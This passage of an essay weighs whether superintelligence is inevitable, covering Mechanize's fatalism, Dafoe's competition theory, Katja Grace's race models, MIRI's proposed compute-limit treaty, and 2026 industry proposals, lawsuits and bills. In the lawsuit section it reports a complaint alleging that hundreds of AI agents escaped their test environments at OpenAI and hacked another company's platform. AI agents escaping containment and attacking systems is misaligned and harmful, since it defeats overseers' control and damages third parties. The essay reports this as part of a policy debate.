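Amodei's argument is about one technology, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people have very little control over technology in general. They run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work, and they think AI that can fully replace human workers will arrive "regardless of what choices we make now". They write that humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a stream running into a valley, which will eventually reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

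Their main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Whole societies also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs, whose civilization had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years, he found irrigated fields, street grids, currency and tax officials.

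These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had become a farmer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. But nobody had forbidden either man to work on aluminium, so their story can't show whether a ban would have failed. And a list of what the Spanish and the Aztecs had in common leaves out what only the Spanish had, such as guns and ocean-going ships.

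Barnett and colleagues discuss cases in which people seem to have refused a technology. They say that the United States could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, but the attempt collapsed within five years. Human cloning seems to them a real counterexample, but they reply that it would take decades or centuries to give a country much of an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

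By the end of this discussion they defend a narrower claim, that people can't prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is more plausible than the claim that the future is already fixed. Nuclear weapons support it only partly, since just nine countries have them more than eighty years after the first test. But stopping most countries from building superintelligence may not be enough, because on Yudkowsky and Soares's view a single builder could kill everyone.

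Barnett and colleagues have criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for making an unfalsifiable claim, but their own theory has a similar defect, because even if a ban holds, they can call it a delay. A delay could also be enough, if scientists used the time to learn how to control superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues are fatalists about full automation in the sense that they think no action could change whether it happens. They welcome it because they expect it to bring great wealth and longer lives. Their essay ends with a job advertisement inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". The invitation makes sense only if people can change *when* the technology arrives, and if engineers can bring it forward by working on it, they can presumably also delay it by refusing to.

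In a reply, the Cosmos Institute calls this outlook "technocalvinism" and says it is closer to faith than to law. It objects that the claim of inevitability excuses people who choose to speed up harmful technologies. That is a reason to distrust the claim when it comes from a company that profits from it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### When competition takes the choice away

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a more careful theory of why technology can look like fate. He published it in 2015, when he was an academic, and explained it in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Historians who study a single invention find people arguing, changing their minds and choosing between designs, while scholars who study whole centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both groups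 can be right, just as wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on a bay while the Moon explains its tides.

In Dafoe's theory, the trends come from competition. A society can ignore a new technology as long as no rival uses it to become richer or stronger. Once a rival does, the society has to adopt the technology too or risk losing its resources. Many societies foresee this and adopt the technology before anyone threatens them. A well-known argument against determinism is that technology opens a door but doesn't make anyone walk through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

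Dafoe's clearest example is Japan, which had cannons and other firearms at the start of the Tokugawa period in the early seventeenth century. According to Dafoe, the government brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Historians disagree about how far Japan really gave up guns, and some stayed in use. But Japan did go about two hundred years without keeping up with European weapons.

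That ended in 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannons and gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop. They asked whether he would bring his ships when he returned, and he said he would bring more. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

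Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could do without modern weapons for so long because the sea made it hard to invade. A country on the open steppe would have had far less time. The case therefore supports both sides of the argument, since a government held back a very useful weapon for generations but lost the power to do so when a country outside its control arrived with a better one.

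Superintelligence differs from Japan's guns in several ways. Perry's cannons gave him power over the Japanese, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would kill its owners too. A worldwide ban would also leave no country outside it to threaten the others as Perry threatened Japan. On the other hand, the Japanese survived the failure of their policy and caught up with the West within decades, whereas humanity might not survive even one failure of a ban on superintelligence.

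In Dafoe's theory, inevitability is a matter of degree that depends on how hard societies are competing. He says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that people share much more of a global culture than they did a hundred years ago, although fear of falling behind an adversary still moves governments. Some critics say that talking about advanced AI as if it were bound to come leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. Dafoe answers that reformers need a realistic idea of what is possible, or they will waste effort on changes that competition will cancel out. If he is right, one company's refusal to build superintelligence would have little effect, but an agreement that eased the competition could achieve a great deal.

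### Technologies people held back

The researcher Katja Grace thinks people exaggerate the strength of these pressures. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she points out that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many possible machines are never built because nobody wants them, and she argues that an AI likely to kill its makers is one of them. People might still build one by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them towards it.

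She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution or for ethical reasons. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists agreed to suspend some of the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, then adopted rules prohibiting certain kinds. Many countries reject human cloning and the genetic modification of babies without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks these techniques could make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

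Sometimes progress is slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If economic incentives were irresistible, somebody would have developed penicillin sooner.

Grace's examples refute the claim that people always develop whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence against Mechanize's narrower claim, because a country that made a strep vaccine first wouldn't have gained quick and overwhelming power over its neighbours. Nuclear and biological weapons come closer to offering such power, but Grace herself wonders whether countries hold back from them only because they aren't very useful.

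She objects more strongly to how people reason about delay. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force at all as unlimited, and so conclude that slowing AI down is worthless if nobody can stop it forever. She also notices that researchers apply a double standard. They have spent many years on the enormously ambitious project of trying to make godlike machines safe, yet they dismiss an international agreement as too ambitious to attempt.

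### How expecting a race can cause one

Grace uses simple games to show that a danger to everyone changes the incentives in a race. In an ordinary arms race, two sides each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is the better choice whatever the other side does. If the rival builds, building too means you lose one unit instead of ten, and if the rival doesn't, building gains you nine.

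Now suppose that if either side builds the weapon, there is a 50% chance that both lose ten units. If you build alone, you use one unit to build it and are equally likely to win or lose ten, so on average you lose one. The table gives your average result in each case.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by doing what the other does. If both expect restraint, they hold back and lose nothing, but if both expect a race, they build and lose six units on average. The belief that nobody can stop the race is therefore self-fulfilling, which is what Amodei says about the belief in doom.

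With these numbers, building is the better choice for a side only if its rival is more than 20% likely to build. But Grace made the numbers up, and she says the real loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the technology. If we raise that loss to 100 units, building is better only if the rival is more than 92% likely to build. So when the stakes are very high, people need to be nearly certain of a race before it makes sense to join one, and a respected executive who says that rivals will build AI anyway gives his listeners that certainty.

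This result depends on how dangerous the technology is. In Grace's version of the game, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, as in an ordinary arms race, and always worse if it is above 90%. Rivals who disagree about the danger may therefore act differently. A company that thinks the risk is 2% might race even if it trusts everyone else to hold back. The real race could therefore owe more to optimism than to a belief in inevitability, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

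Even if you face a determined rival, you may do better by not racing. Grace built a more detailed model in which you and a rival each divide your effort between making AI more powerful and making it safer, and the rival benefits from half of your safety work. In one of her examples, the rival puts no effort into safety, and AI built without any safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Your best choice is still to put all your effort into safety, even though the rival will then certainly finish first. Grace warns that her models are probably not very good, and uses them only to show that the case for racing is much less obvious than it sounds.

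Grace also considers the usual argument about China from China's side. If only the fear that China would continue keeps the United States from slowing down, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree. She thinks people overlook such options because they consider only what their own country or company can do alone.

### What the companies proposed in 2026

By September 2026 Amodei was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. According to an Associated Press report that month, he had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let rival companies discuss safety without breaking competition law. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for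 slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

Amodei evidently thought that talks between companies could change what they do, since a waiver would otherwise be pointless. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because he had already written in January that a common legal framework could handle the race between companies in democratic countries. An American waiver would also do nothing about the authoritarian governments he expected to keep going.

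OpenAI's leaders went further in November, when Jakub Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits, with perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and better models have lower perplexity. Companies could therefore limit the power of their models by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity.

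A week later, on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

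They also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. They concede much more than Amodei did in January, because they treat never building superintelligence as a real option. They don't say that this option is likely, or that OpenAI alone could stop others from building it. The commitment would mean the most if OpenAI kept it even though a rival refused to make it.

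Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

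Kaplan was disputing how to measure a limit, and he would have had little reason to offer help if he thought no limit could work. But his objection also gives a technical reason for Amodei's doubt about enforcement. If Kaplan is right, a company could stay within an agreed perplexity limit while using reinforcement learning to build a much more dangerous model, and its rivals couldn't tell this from the model's perplexity.

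## Does campaigning for a pause break with the idea of technology as fate?

People who want to stop superintelligence altogether also face Kaplan's problem, because they have to explain how anyone could check that nobody was building it. Some of the most pessimistic have spent years working on an answer, and can specify which chips governments would have to count and which training runs they would have to forbid. This work suggests that they don't think the future is fixed. But their plans rely heavily on technology, and many of them hope that somebody will build superintelligence one day.

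### MIRI's change of plan

MIRI had abandoned plans before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. It began a large engineering research programme in 2017, but at the end of 2020 Soares reported that the programme had largely failed.

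In 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. It now wanted the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. If governments weren't ready to do that, they could at least build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

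Bourgon explained that MIRI had become less hopeful about research and more hopeful about politics. OpenAI's latest models had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, which suggested that researchers had less time to solve alignment. Meanwhile, the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and Senator Chuck Schumer had opened a forum in the US Senate by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he chose it because every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to succeed.

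One MIRI staff member dissented in the announcement. This person thought MIRI was best at research, and that over the next few years it would achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by pressing for laws. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

### From six months to an indefinite ban

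The campaign for a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but the leading companies carried on with their work.

Yudkowsky thought the letter's demands were far too modest. In an article for TIME that month, he argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the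 cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

The airstrikes got most of the attention. One critic, who put the risk of doom below 20%, called it insane to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. Defenders replied that treaties against biological weapons also ultimately depend on force, and that governments had bombed installations in other countries without setting off a war. But those countries had no nuclear weapons. Whether such a strike could ever make sense depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction and increase the risk of nuclear war, and nobody has good figures for either.

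Alarming as it is, the proposal answers Yudkowsky's own question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, which no fatalist could do.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. These two conditions replaced the six months of the first letter. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute emphasises that AI tools could still help people to flourish and to solve pressing problems. By the end of the month, almost 65,000 people had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security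 adviser Susan Rice, and researchers at the companies trying to build superintelligence.

### How a treaty would work

The Statement leaves open how anyone would enforce a ban. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI published a detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, somebody elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to bring in or restrain nearly everyone else.

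The main limit is on the number of arithmetical operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Nobody may do it |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| Fewer than 10²² | Developers need no approval |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale under the proposed pause. People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as driving cars.

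Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce these limits because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by tracing sales, measuring electricity use, making surprise inspections and listening to whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, if each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would have to run for about two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the monitored chips, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of the inspectors' work.

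Counting chips wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep getting the same performance from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. The draft therefore also forbids research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so officials could check on them through interviews and reports from whistleblowers.

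If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means" to disrupt the project. The draft is vaguer on this point than Yudkowsky was. The halt might last for decades, and before ending it governments might require several years of proven success in alignment research, agreement among experts on which methods work, and a single project under international monitoring.

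Other campaigners have similar ideas. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) suggests a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hardware would report to both its owner and the agency how much computing it had done.

These plans partly answer Amodei, who doubts that anyone could enforce a halt or persuade authoritarian governments to accept one. Scher and colleagues explain how enforcement might work, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages. They think their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. It could fail if people learn to build powerful AI with few chips, or if governments set up large secret facilities before adopting the plan, and both become more likely the longer governments wait.

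### A lawsuit and three bills

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits sought faster action by asking a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, say the companies are violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include using AI to improve itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which reported that no court had yet ruled on the claims.

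*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with harm that has already happened. The plaintiffs write that in July, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI didn't find out for days. The plaintiffs then use the executives' own warnings as evidence against them, citing Amodei's 25% estimate and a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

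Here the plaintiffs use a p(doom) as evidence for a court order. This makes sense only if the number depends on what the companies do next, since a court order can't prevent something that will happen anyway. The plaintiffs also directly dispute the claim of inevitability, complaining that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

If the campaigners win, they will have shown that somebody can stop these five companies. That wouldn't show that somebody can stop AI, because the order wouldn't bind companies in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would gain only about six months unless other governments joined in.

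Congress has wider powers, and Democrats who want to regulate AI won control of it in the November elections. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None was law when they wrote on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

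Some rules subject AI to inspection without slowing its development. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version of the FRONTIER Act that its sponsors introduced in July, which included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could do all of this and still build more powerful models as fast as it liked. The revised act would let a regulator block a model but sets no binding safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on how willing the regulator was to use that power.

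The MONITOR Act would do more to slow companies down, because they would need a licence before releasing an advanced model. But this wouldn't by itself prevent a company from training the model and using it internally, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence could kill everyone even if it were never released.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to slowing AI development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and like the other two bills, it would apply in only one country.

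### Who could stop what

Campaigners for a halt describe technology as a series of decisions by particular people, whereas those who regard it as fate usually describe a process that nobody directs. The campaigners address their demands to five companies, two governments, the makers of a few kinds of chip, or a judge in San Francisco. In this respect they have broken with Ellul, who opens the last chapter of *The Technological Society* by saying of the technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided", though he allowed in his foreword that a mass awakening could prove him wrong.

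The campaigners also oppose one technology, whereas Ellul wrote about technique as a whole. Scher and colleagues want to protect self-driving cars, and even Yudkowsky considered an exception for AI that solves problems in biology. Ellul would probably have thought this naive, because he believed that techniques depend on one another and advance together. But that dependence also helps the campaigners, because powerful AI requires advanced chips, and chips require equipment that few companies can make. Governments that control either the chips or the equipment can hold up everything that depends on them.

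### Wilkinson's question

John Wilkinson, who translated Ellul's book into English, raised a difficulty for plans like these in his 1964 introduction. If changing technology's course takes a massive technological intervention, he asked, how can that intervention be more than another technical scheme?

MIRI's draft treaty is open to Ellul's criticism of technical solutions. Ellul mocked the principle that "a technical problem demands a technical solution", and he called the devices that people invent to master earlier devices "techniques of the second degree". A chip built to report how people use it fits that description well, and so do limits on computing power that experts would keep adjusting. The Statement on Superintelligence also leaves a large part of the decision to technicians, because its first condition is a scientific consensus.

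However, Ellul's main complaint was that people automatically adopt whatever method works best. The treaty would make them give up the most effective known ways of building AI and stop looking for better ones. It would use technical means to impose restraint, like someone who puts a time lock on a biscuit tin.

The Statement's other condition is public support, which isn't technical. A campaign that won it would look something like the awakening that Ellul said could change technique's course. The resemblance is limited, because Ellul hoped people would defend their freedom and spiritual life, while most signatories are probably more worried about staying alive.

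A follower of Heidegger would see the will to master throughout the campaign for a pause. The campaigners want superintelligence to be controllable, and the treaty would have officials track chips and people with dangerous skills in much the same way. This criticism may be fair, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to reject the treaty, because a government worried about lethal machines can sign it without first ridding its citizens of the will to master.

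Many campaigners also want superintelligence to be built eventually. MIRI's leaders have written that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it, and the draft treaty's title refers only to preventing its "premature" creation. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should use a halt to make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to these smarter successors. Ellul would probably not have seen this as resistance to technique. Other supporters of a halt would be content if nobody ever built superintelligence.

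Campaigners who hope for a later superintelligence have kept much of their enthusiasm for technology but abandoned the belief that technology is fate. By saying "not yet," they claim that they can choose when to build something and on what conditions, which Mechanize's founders deny.

### The cost of enforcement

Critics of a halt worry about the powers governments would need to enforce it. Under MIRI's draft, states would search for chips, monitor how people use them, forbid some research and watch the researchers. Ellul, who discussed the totalitarian state among the effects of technique, might have expected such a remedy to make things worse.

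Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if somebody built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a reply to critics who think alignment might succeed. It has less force for anyone who shares MIRI's expectation that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since nobody would then be left to hold power.

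They also reply that governments already do similar things. The United States inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. International inspectors also visit nuclear sites in democracies such as Germany and Japan, and neither has become a police state as a result. Scher and colleagues would reduce the danger further by defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent.

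The nuclear comparison shows that countries can strictly control one dangerous technology and remain free. But few businesses use enriched uranium, while many use AI chips, and the treaty would stop research that thousands of people now do openly. Scher and colleagues also mention that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, which a critic could reasonably take as a reason not to expand it. Nuclear controls have also failed at times, as when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. The world survived that failure, but MIRI believes it would not survive a similar one with superintelligence.

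The ban on research is probably the hardest part for a free society to accept, but it would limit how many people the state has to watch. Without it, better methods would make smaller and smaller computers dangerous, until governments had to monitor the ones in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and say it would be wrong. People who want a lasting halt but reject limits on research would need another way to stop methods from improving. Those who also reject a halt have to accept the risk of superintelligence, or hope that researchers solve alignment in time.

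### Campaigning without much hope

People can campaign against a disaster out of duty while believing that nothing can prevent it. Signing the Statement takes almost no effort and is very weak evidence of what the signer hopes. How campaigners choose between plans is better evidence of whether they are fatalists.

MIRI's leaders have changed plans when they thought the odds had changed. They gave up a research programme they had spent years on because they no longer expected it to work, and turned to politics when the public proved more receptive than they had thought. Someone acting purely from duty would not have had these reasons to switch. Even the staff member who dissented was arguing about which work would do more good.

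Bourgon's announcement seems to come from someone who thinks the new plan has a small chance of working and is still worth trying. A sceptic might reply that an organisation that depends on donations has to announce a new plan whenever the old one fails, whatever its staff privately believe. But someone writing to raise money would have little reason to tell donors that the new plan was very unlikely to save them.

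Scher and colleagues are more specific, estimating how much time a halt would gain depending on which countries joined it. They think a worldwide halt of five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Their estimates of the danger depend on what governments do, which is the opposite of fatalism, even though they admit that no government is ready to act on their views.

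Their argument also implies that this could change. If governments wait until a few ordinary computers are enough to build a superintelligence, inspectors will not be able to stop anyone from building one. Someone who then said that nobody could stop superintelligence would be a fatalist about it, and might be right.
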